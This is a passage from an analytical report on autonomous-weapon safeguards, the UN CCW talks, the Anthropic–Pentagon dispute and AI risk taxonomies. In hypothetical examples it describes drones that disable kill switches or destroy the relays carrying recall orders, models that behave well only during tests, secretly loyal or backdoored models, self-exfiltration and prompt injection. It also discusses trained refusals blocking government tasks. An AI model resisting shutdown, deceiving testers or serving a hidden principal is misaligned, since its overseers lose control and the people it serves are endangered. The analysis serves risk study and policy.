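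The command does not exist yet. Vincent obtained a memo of 30 November that sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead the command, and a date of 1 October 2027 for its first operations. Congress must authorise a new combatant command. The memo's two signatories wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

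None of this changes the tests a weapon has to pass, but it may change who is responsible for them. The directive assigns design and testing to the military departments, the defence agencies and one combatant command, Special Operations Command. If the new command starts to develop its own drones, the revised directive should add it to that list. The general requirements apply throughout the department in any case.

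The command's approved mission is to build cheap crewless systems rapidly and in large numbers, "while winning the cost exchange". The mission is one sentence long and includes nothing about failures. If the command succeeds, one shared fault or stolen key could affect far more drones than it would today.

### What the UN drafts cover

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2013 they agreed to hold informal expert meetings, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts then took over.

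In 2019 the members endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles. Under one, a state that develops or acquires autonomous weapons should consider physical security, protection against hacking and data spoofing, and the risks of terrorist acquisition and proliferation. These considerations all concern weapons falling into the wrong hands, through capture or sale. Another principle is that risk assessments should be part of design and testing, which is a suitable way to address malfunction.

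Under another principle, policymakers should not anthropomorphize the technology. This was a reasonable precaution in a debate full of references to the Terminator. But it does not rebut Omohundro's argument, because his chess robot needs no human feelings to resist being unplugged.

The group later began drafting possible elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as of 18 December 2025, describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. This is close to the American definition.

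Under this draft, a state may not use an autonomous weapon if it cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the laws of war require. States should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. These restrictions work whatever the cause. The 50 drones in the earlier example, with 8 munitions each, made 400 wrong attacks. With a limit of two attacks per drone they could have made only

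50 × 2 = 100

whether a bug or an enemy had set them off. The limit fails if an intruder can raise it, or if the weapon can.

One clause comes closer than anything in the American directive to addressing a machine that departs from its orders. Under it, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would rule out a drone that taught itself during a flight to treat ambulances as targets. But the drone that destroyed the relay truck had learned in a simulator to seek points, months before it took off, and could have kept seeking them without changing any of its mission parameters.

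The draft also says that states should ensure that they can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself. A timer that cuts the power after an hour would help against all three causes, because it needs no radio link and does not depend on the software. The draft does not say that the mechanism must be independent of the software, so a state could comply with a command that the software carries out.

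The December draft does not mention hacking or theft, although one of the 2019 principles was devoted to them. The draft bars states from transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, but a terrorist could steal a lawful one. The omission may reflect the purpose of the talks, since the laws of war deal more with how the parties to a conflict use their weapons than with how they secure them. Delegates may also have thought the 2019 principle was enough.

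| Provision | Malfunction | Capture | Betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: realistic tests against adaptive adversaries | Yes | Yes, for tricks the testers think of | Only if the weapon behaves in tests as it would in war |
| US: anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures | Hardly | Yes, but weakly against insiders | Hardly |
| US: ability to deactivate and quickly reprogram | Yes | Yes, unless the intruder blocks it | Only if the weapon cannot block it |
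| UN, 2019: hacking, spoofing, terrorists and proliferation | No | Yes | No |
| UN, 2025: no weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| UN, 2025: limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks | Caps the damage | Caps it, unless the intruder can change the limits | Caps it, unless the weapon can change them |
| UN, 2025: no significant changes by the weapon to its own mission | Yes, if learning goes wrong | Hardly | Partly, but not for aims learned in training |

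### "Predictable" and "reliable"

Some delegations objected during the chair's consultations in January 2026 that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The language was back by July, and the International Committee of the Red Cross praised the July draft and asked states to preserve it. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) singles out a requirement that the functions for identifying, selecting and attacking targets be adequately predictable and reliable.

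This requirement mainly addresses malfunction, because a weapon that is highly reliable in trials can still obey a forged order or be fooled by a painted pattern. The accompanying demand that the weapon's operation be explainable would have been the most useful part against betrayal, because a machine that followed orders only until it passed its tests might appear completely predictable during them.

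The committee also wanted two rules that apply even to weapons that work properly. One would forbid autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would allow them to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus, by contrast, becomes a lawful target while soldiers are using it, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the drone arrives. Earlier drafts had included the second rule, but the July draft dropped it.

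The experts held their last session from 31 August to 4 September. On the final day, American and Russian opposition put an agreement in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The group still adopted a report by consensus, and its chair presented it to the next committee, according to a UN transcript. Nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, 2026, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*), making progress on a question they had discussed since 2014.

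Three weeks later, citing three people with knowledge of the talks and documents it had seen, the Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had rewritten the text on the last day. 谭 relays that they met with the UN's cameras off and civil-society observers out of the room. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and small delegations could not keep up with the changes. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, dates the revisions to the final 15 hours. The revisions removed a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner, a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected, and a reference to ethical considerations. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) lists the human review requirement first among the losses.

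The American position is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own policy. The 2023 directive includes "reliable" among its principles for AI and requires weapons to function as anticipated. But a government may not want other countries to hold it to a standard it accepts for itself, especially while it is rewriting its own rules.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report did not reflect all the group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. It urged states to begin negotiations at the convention's Review Conference in November.

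### Six days in November

The Review Conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*). Russia delayed the agenda on the first day. By the midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The leading proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

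Løvold, who plainly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, gives the fullest account of what happened next in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which meant that delegates had not agreed on them. On Friday a new version proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. The Straits Times reported in *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) that the talks ran past their deadline that evening, with Russia among the countries holding back and negotiators considering a non-binding deal.

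During the night the supporters gave up one phrase after another. The protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" this instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its chief delegate was said to lack instructions from Moscow permitting any negotiations. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

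Accounts of who was to blame differ in emphasis. Stanciuc names Russia as the country that blocked formal negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to both the United States and Russia. Løvold does too, but the specific objections in his report of the last hours came from Russia. The United States had less need to object if Russia was going to object anyway.

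The result is a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with talks to continue until 2028. The members have not decided whether the instrument will be binding or what it will contain. Their 2021 mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022), and in 2023 they moved on to formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). Because the talks still require consensus, Russia and the United States can each veto a treaty. Supporters who want one sooner will have to negotiate it outside the convention, without the consent of these two countries, which are among the most likely to use the weapons.

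## Safeguards against one cause that worsen another

A kill switch is a command that shuts a weapon down from a distance. Lin and colleagues considered one for military robots in 2008 and noted that the enemy might exploit it. An army installs the switch to stop a malfunctioning robot, but the same command stops working robots, so an enemy would try hard to learn it.

Other safeguards have similar drawbacks.

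| Safeguard | Malfunction | Capture | Betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote shutdown | Helps: the crew can stop the weapon before anyone knows what is wrong | Helps if the owner can still reach the weapon; harms if the enemy learns to send the command | Helps only if the machine cannot block it; harms if the machine attacks whoever holds the switch |
| Permanent radio link | Helps: someone can see an error and step in | Harms: the enemy can jam it, hijack it or trace it to the crew | Helps until the machine cuts it |
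| A human approving each attack | Helps if the person has time and independent information | Helps against decoys that a person would recognise; does nothing if the enemy controls the approvals | Helps if the weapon cannot fire without approval; does nothing if the machine misleads the person |
| Identical software across a fleet | Helps: all the testing goes into one version, and one repair fixes every weapon; harms if a fault gets through, because every weapon has it | Harms: one trick works on the whole fleet | Harms: every copy has the same aim |
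| A machine able to refuse unlawful orders | Helps if the operator is mistaken; harms if the machine is | Helps against forged orders and rogue officers; harms if the enemy can stage a reason to refuse | Harms: the machine can disobey and appear to be following the law |

Some of these safeguards depend on others. A distant crew needs the radio link to approve attacks or shut the drone down, so an enemy who jams it disables three safeguards at once.

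Armies seldom think of identical software as a safeguard, but it lets them concentrate their testing. Suppose an army could afford the 30,000 trials needed to show an error rate below one in 10,000, but wanted ten versions, so that no single trick would work on the whole fleet. Each version would get 3,000, which is enough to rule out only error rates above one in 1,000:

0.999³'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An enemy's trick would work on at most a tenth of the army's drones, but the army's assurance against ordinary faults would be ten times weaker. The army would also have to write and test most repairs ten times.

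### What a kill switch is worth

Suppose that a fault occurs in 1 per cent of a drone's missions and costs the owner 100 each time, in whatever unit the owner prefers. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A kill switch lets the crew avert 80 per cent of that damage, so it saves

0.01 × 100 × 0.8 = 0.8 per mission

An enemy who gains the switch can use it to bring the drone down, which costs the owner 20. If p is the chance of this on any mission, the switch is worth

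0.8 − 20p

This falls to zero when p is 0.04, so the owner should keep the switch only if p is below that.

The army can estimate the first three numbers from its own tests and records, but p depends on what the enemy knows. It also depends on how quickly the army notices a theft. If the enemy steals the shutdown code once a year and uses it on every mission until the army changes it, p is the share of the year in which the stolen code works:

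0.04 × 365 ≈ 15 days

An army that needs three weeks to notice a stolen code would do better without the switch. Giving each drone its own code would help, because one theft would then put only one drone at risk.

But an enemy would wait for a day when losing the drone matters more than average. On the morning of an offensive, when troops are relying on the drone, the loss might be 200. If the enemy saves the switch for such missions, the limit on p drops to 0.8 ÷ 200, or 0.4 per cent.

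### A machine that expects the switch

The figure of 80 per cent came from faults, which do not react to the switch. Now suppose that the trouble in that 1 per cent of missions comes from software like that in the last version of the burnt trucks, which pursues points and plans around recall orders. It disables the switch before it attacks, so the switch averts nothing. If it does this by destroying a relay truck worth 30, those missions cost 130 instead of 100, and the switch is worth

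0.01 × (100 − 130) = −0.3 per mission

The army would be worse off with the switch even if no enemy ever interfered with it. Its records might not show this, because software that obeyed during trials and resisted only in war would still produce the reassuring 80 per cent. A more effective switch could make matters worse, since the software would lose more points when it was used and so have a stronger reason to disable the switch.

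The robot in the off-switch game leaves its switch alone because it treats an order to stop as useful information, but somebody would first have to build a drone with those doubts. A cruder answer is an independent timer that cuts the power after an hour. Say it averts only half the damage from a fault and also ruins 1 per cent of sound missions, at a cost of 20 each:

0.01 × 100 × 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.01 × 20 ≈ 0.3 per mission

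The timer is less than half as useful as the switch against ordinary faults. But the enemy cannot trigger it by radio, and the software cannot block it or talk anyone out of using it. An army unsure which danger it faced might reasonably prefer the timer.

### Jamming and the radio link in Ukraine

A radio link lets a person watch an attack and call it off, but it tends to fail close to the target. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the crew is 10 kilometres from the drone, an enemy jammer is 1 kilometre from it, and both transmit with the same power, the jammer's signal arrives

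(10 ÷ 1)² = 100 times stronger

When the drone is only 200 metres from the jammer, the jammer's advantage is 2,500 to one. Directional antennas and signals that hop between frequencies help the crew, but the jammer's shorter distance to the drone still favours the defender. Authentication cannot get the crew's orders through the noise.

Armies in Ukraine have responded by automating more of the drone's task. With terminal guidance, a pilot selects a vehicle and software steers the final stretch, so jamming near the target comes too late. Like the HARM missile, such a drone would count as semi-autonomous under American policy, though nobody may be able to stop it once the pilot has selected the target. For the drones that killed two soldiers near Bakhmut, the human decision came even earlier, when people chose an area rather than a specific target.

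A commander has a clear reason to accept this. Suppose jamming stops seven of every ten piloted drones, while of every ten autonomous ones, eight hit the right target, one hits a wrong target and one misses (these numbers are also invented). The commander gets eight hits instead of three, but most of the harm falls on whoever is standing beside the wrong target.

The Russian drone that reached Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so Ukraine had no radio link to jam or hijack. Leaving out the antenna protected the drone against capture but also removed the main remedy for a malfunction. A link might not have saved the three people the drone killed, because its crew had sent it to blow up a petrol station and would have had little time to react.

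Armies can counter jamming without turning to autonomy. Russia and Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries video and orders without a radio signal to jam. The crew keeps control until impact, and an enemy would have to cut the fibre or physically reach it to interfere. But the fibre's length limits the drone's range, the spool adds weight, and the fibre may snag on a tree. Those limits matter less for an attack on a nearby trench than for one on a city far behind the front, where autonomy is more useful.

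### Orders a machine might refuse

Soldiers have a duty to refuse a plainly criminal order. Arkin's ethical governor would give a robot a limited power to do the same. If it worked reliably, the robot would refuse a dictator's order to fire on a crowd, which would restore a check that Human Rights Watch feared losing. The governor would also help against capture, because a rogue officer or a thief with a stolen password can send an order that passes every authenticity test, and only a machine that evaluates the order's content could reject it.

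Lin and colleagues, however, listed the refusal of an "otherwise-legitimate order" among the worries about military robots, separately from malfunction and hacking. A robot that mistakes an incoming missile for an airliner may refuse to shoot and let the missile kill the people the robot was protecting. An enemy who knows the robot's rules can also cause refusals, perhaps by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. If every drone runs the same software, the whole fleet may then hold its fire at the same time.

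Allowing a machine to refuse orders would also make it easier for the machine to hide an aim of its own. It could decline an attack that conflicted with that aim and cite the laws of war, and its log would look just like that of a machine that had refused because of those laws. An army can limit this danger by allowing the machine to refuse orders to fire but not orders to stop. The governor roughly follows this rule, since it can only suppress attacks.

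Someone has to write the rules for when a weapon should refuse an order. A dictator would leave them out. If the manufacturer writes them, the army may come to depend on a company to judge what the army should do in a war.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

That last problem was central to the dispute that led the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. These are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can also carry out tasks by themselves. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the court papers call the Department of War, nevertheless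 awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic named malfunction as the danger of using Claude in autonomous weapons. The company believed that Claude could not yet do such work reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that the company was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. The company also objected to surveillance, partly for reasons that would apply even if the AI worked properly. It argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

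The Pentagon raised a different danger, that a supplier could alter or withhold its product. In a memo of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party". In this report's terms, that is adversarial capture by a disloyal insider. Defense Secretary Hegseth had already accused the company of "betrayal" and of seeking "veto power" over military decisions, but he meant its executives. Neither side argued that Claude had turned against the military for reasons of its own.

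The two sides may have been closer on the weapons themselves than this suggests. Fox News reported that a Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides disagreed largely over who should decide. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

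Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A phone call to a company would be a poor safeguard for a ship with only seconds to respond. However, the California judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the limits in its terms of use.

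On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems. Alternatively, he said, he would declare Claude essential to national security and compel the company to supply it without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally labelled it a supply chain risk. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here".

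### Did Anthropic hold a switch?

*No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reported that Anthropic told an appeals court in April it had no kill switch. The evidence in California supported this. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see how people use it. The model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its contractors test before they use it.

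The government changed its argument as this became clear. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might well "alter or even shut off" Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about updates, and by the summer government lawyers were warning that the company might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

A poisoned version of the model is a more plausible danger than a remote switch. A model with a hidden trigger, like the classifier that reacted to yellow triangles, could pass every ordinary test. But other suppliers' models could also contain such triggers, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The remaining question was whether to trust Anthropic. The judge saw no reason to infer from an open argument about contract terms that the company would secretly commit sabotage, and a saboteur would have had little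 reason to start such an argument.

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The judge found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic's conduct did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, replied that the ruling gave too little weight to "operational uncertainty" when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

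### Where the case stands

The Pentagon had applied the label under two laws, and the challenge under the second went to a different court. On 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. He wrote that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had then left the department unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

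A trained refusal comes with the model and works without any help from the company, so this argument does not depend on a kill switch. It is a serious concern for an army that has built a model into its operations. But the examples in the California record are weak. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before it acted that the company had no objection. The ban on autonomous weapons was a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

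The wording of the two laws may explain some of the disagreement. The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it, which is easier to apply to an American company that shapes its own product. Even so, the dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, concluded that the law did not authorise the Pentagon's action, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

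At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its supplier could justify the label, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. The two judges thus saw unpredictability, which Anthropic had given as its reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons, as a possible reason to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's systems altogether.

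The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Whatever the court decides, the Pentagon can choose another supplier. Anthropic never disputed that, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change.

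## How current AI risk categories sort the same causes

Anthropic kept Claude out of autonomous weapons because the model might make mistakes, and the Pentagon excluded Claude because Anthropic might tamper with it. People who write about AI risk in general sort the same causes, mostly without weapons in mind. Four of their schemes, published between 2019 and 2026, often classify the same event differently because each starts from a different question.

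Four versions of the drone that hunts supply trucks bring out the differences:

- The targeting model is faulty and misreads trucks in snow.
- An enemy steals the model. A spy copies its weights, the numbers that training produced, and the enemy installs them in its own drones.
- The model has a hidden loyalty. A senior engineer at the manufacturer has secretly trained it to hold fire on any unit commanded by one particular general, who is planning a coup.
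- The model resists correction and destroys the relay that sends its recall orders.

### Four questions about one event

By 2019 analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, thought this left too much out. They asked whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. Preventing misuse means changing a malicious person's motives or access, and preventing an accident means changing an engineer's competence or caution. They added structural risks, which changing any one person's behaviour would do little to reduce. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced countries to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped to spread the war even though the trains ran as intended. Flash war is a structural risk in this sense.

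What looks like an accident can also have structural causes. One of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in early 2018, although it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Commentators blamed the car's vision software, much as reporters had blamed software for the deaths at Lohatla. Nobody meant any harm, but "accident" seems too lenient a word. In an online discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant placed negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah commented that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

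Shah later led Google DeepMind's scheme, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), to which Dafoe also contributed. The scheme sorts risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because that largely determines the safeguards. In misuse, the user deliberately causes harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm the developer did not intend. If the AI did not know, the harm is a mistake. Structural risks come from interactions in which no single agent is at fault. The scheme therefore splits the old category of accidents into misalignment and mistakes, though Shah and colleagues warn that the risk areas overlap.

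Much depends on the meaning of "knowingly". Shah and colleagues count a harm as misalignment if it has an intrinsic reason, a factor within the AI or its training that the designers would not endorse. Loan software that rejects applicants from minorities meets this test, but a joke about death told to someone at a funeral does not, because nobody had told the AI about the funeral. The faulty targeting model could be a case of either mistake or misalignment. If it simply lacks the ability to recognise trucks under snow, burning them was a mistake, but if someone carelessly mislabelled its training photographs, the reason is intrinsic and the harm counts as misalignment.

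The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence written for policymakers, separates harmful uses such as cyberattacks from malfunctions and from systemic risks such as job losses. It distinguishes harmful use from malfunction mainly by whether a person meant to cause harm. A machine's own aim does not create a separate category, so the chapter on malfunctions covers both unreliable AI and AI that escapes human control. One section covers failures such as a chatbot inventing a legal precedent, and another covers those such as a machine resisting being shut down.

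Companies can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to meet some of their obligations under the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, sorts risks by outcome and names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It lists causes such as misalignment, poor reliability and vulnerability to theft separately as "sources", so one cause can lead to several risks and one risk can have several causes. The AI Act exempts purely military systems, so the code would not apply to the drone, which is used here only to test the code's categories.

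| Case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty targeting model | Accident | Mistake, or misalignment if the training data was wrong | Malfunction (reliability) | None of the four named risks; poor reliability is a source |
| Stolen model | Misuse | Misuse | Harmful use | Security breach, then whichever risk the thief creates |
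| Hidden loyalty | Misuse | Misuse and misalignment, if the engineer acted against the company's wishes | Split between attacks on AI, reliability and loss of control | Insider threat, then whichever risk follows |
| Model that resists correction | Accident | Misalignment | Malfunction (loss of control) | Loss of control |

The categories differ most in the bottom row, and the difference affects what people do next. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their research plan because they expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most of them, but they devote much of the plan to misalignment. Someone who read "accident" or "malfunction" might send the drone back for more test flights, which could miss the problem if the machine can recognise tests and behave differently during them.

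### A loyalty that somebody planted

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users being told. That actor, called the principal, might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company.

The general's drone combines capture with something close to betrayal. An insider corrupted it, but neither the engineer nor the general has to send it an order once it is flying. The model recognises by itself when to act against the army that owns it, and does so. If it also hides its loyalty during tests or resists retraining, it behaves like a machine with its own aim, although the aim came from a person. The loyalty could also malfunction if the model mistook another unit for the general's.

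Under the definitions of Shah and colleagues, if the engineer acted in secret, the engineer misused the model and the model became misaligned. But if the company's chief executive ordered the training, the model is arguably doing what its developer intended. Neither misuse nor misalignment then clearly applies, because both require harm against the developer's intent. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats company leaders and states as the two main worries. Senior executives and technical leads can access the training systems and bypass security, and they will be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over.

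The EU code handles this better because its definition of "insider threats" includes senior management. But the company itself has to carry out the protective measures, so they might not do much to constrain a chief executive.

A loyalty can also appear without anyone planting it. One widely available model systematically consulted a particular person's views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, xAI, called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*. That explanation may well be right, but a user who saw only the answers could not have told an accidental loyalty from a planted one.

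### What "loss of control" has come to mean

In the 2012 American directive, the full phrase was loss of control "to unauthorized parties", which meant capture. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found a similar meaning in other defence documents, some of them about nuclear weapons, and also found the phrase applied to mishaps in air combat and to interference with command and control. Scharre used it for both broken and hacked weapons. In the car industry it can mean that a vehicle has departed from the path its driver intended. These texts mostly concern capture or malfunction and hardly mention machines with their own purposes.

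AI safety researchers usually have such a machine in mind. The international report defines loss of control as AI operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It mainly discusses active loss, in which the AI undermines control. In passive loss, people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer govern important decisions, and the report discusses similar scenarios under systemic risks. Shah and colleagues divide the risks similarly, placing active loss under misalignment and gradual loss under structural risks.

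In the 2012 directive, control passes to someone, while in the international report nobody has it, and this difference matters for hidden loyalties. The drone with a hidden loyalty fits the older meaning better because it still serves the general. A strict reading of the newer definition excludes it, although the international report says that someone might design or instruct an AI to undermine control. The EU code refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", without specifying which humans.

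The definitions also differ on how severe an event must be. When the drone destroys its own army's relay truck, nobody can direct it or shut it down, so the EU wording seems to cover the event. The international definition does not, because the drone will run out of fuel in a few hours. Stix and colleagues grade events by severity and by how hard they are to stop. They reserve "strict" loss of control for permanent catastrophes such as human extinction, and call contained, less harmful events "deviations". Three burnt trucks would be a deviation whether the cause was snow, spoofing or the drone's pursuit of points.

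American legislation could bring ordinary faults back under the phrase "loss of control". A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, counts it as loss of control when an AI "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. Read literally, that includes a drone that flies two valleys too far west because of snow. Apollo Research, where Stix and colleagues did their work, observes that some definitions implicitly include failures that already happen, while others implicitly require a far more advanced AI. Researchers still use the phrase, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk.

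Stix and colleagues expect that either misalignment or a "pure malfunction" could trigger a loss of control, and that pure malfunctions might occur even if researchers solved alignment. They do not list theft or hacking as a separate trigger, and the phrase "loss of control" largely no longer covers capture.

### Broad categories or narrow ones?

Broad categories suit people who have to respond before they know the cause. Causes also combine. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights, which is both misuse and misalignment. The international report describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website. An AI agent that reads the page follows them against its user's wishes, and to the user it appears to have turned against them.

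Some safeguards work even when nobody knows the cause of the problem. Stix and colleagues recommend restricting where an AI works, what it can act on and what it has permission to do, partly because researchers still understand too little about what makes an AI likely to cause a loss of control. Scharre's limits on a weapon's range and ammunition follow similar reasoning. The EU code uses one term, "(self-)exfiltration", for weights leaving secure storage, whether a thief takes them or the model copies itself out. An alarm that detects the copying is useful in either case, and security staff can investigate the cause afterwards.

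Prevention is harder to organise this way, since background checks on engineers, for example, do not prevent failures caused by snow. A red team needs advantages that an ordinary tester does not, because a real enemy may put in far more effort than the team can. Shah and colleagues suggest giving the team full knowledge of the defences, or weakening the defences for the test. They would also restrict and monitor a possibly misaligned AI as if it were an untrusted employee.

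Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current methods of aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably follows instructions may also follow those of whoever steals it. They think that alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and that robustness, control of the AI and good governance are also needed. Grouping misuse and misalignment together as "unsafe AI" could easily hide this trade-off.

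Combined statistics can mislead too. Suppose a regulator records 100 incidents of "loss of control" in a year, 90 from faults and 10 from attacks. The next year better testing halves the faults, while attackers learn from experience and succeed twice as often (these numbers are invented):

45 + 20 = 65

The total has fallen by 35 per cent, which looks like progress, but the part that adapts has doubled.

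Hidden loyalties give another reason to keep the category narrow. A planted loyalty has to benefit somebody in particular, so auditors can test whether a model treats certain people or organisations unusually well. That test may miss a goal that arose by accident in training, because such a goal need not favour anyone.

The EU code comes closest to a sensible compromise, because a company can watch for all three causes together and still prevent each one in its own way. Its definition of insider threats covers all three by including hostile people, hostile AI models and accidental leaks. It then prescribes background checks for staff, sandboxes (closed environments that a program should not be able to leave) for models, and inspections of training data for tampering.

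### Which weaknesses of the weapons debate remain

The current categories help most with betrayal, against which Lin and colleagues had little to offer in 2008 beyond further study. In the international report, the risk depends on whether an AI has the capabilities to undermine control, whether it tends to use them that way, and whether its surroundings give it the opportunity. Each condition suggests something to test or restrict. Limiting a drone's access to its own radio, for example, doesn't require deciding whether Skynet is plausible. The tendency can come from a badly specified goal or from a person's instructions, and the report defines the relevant capabilities without assuming that the machine is conscious.

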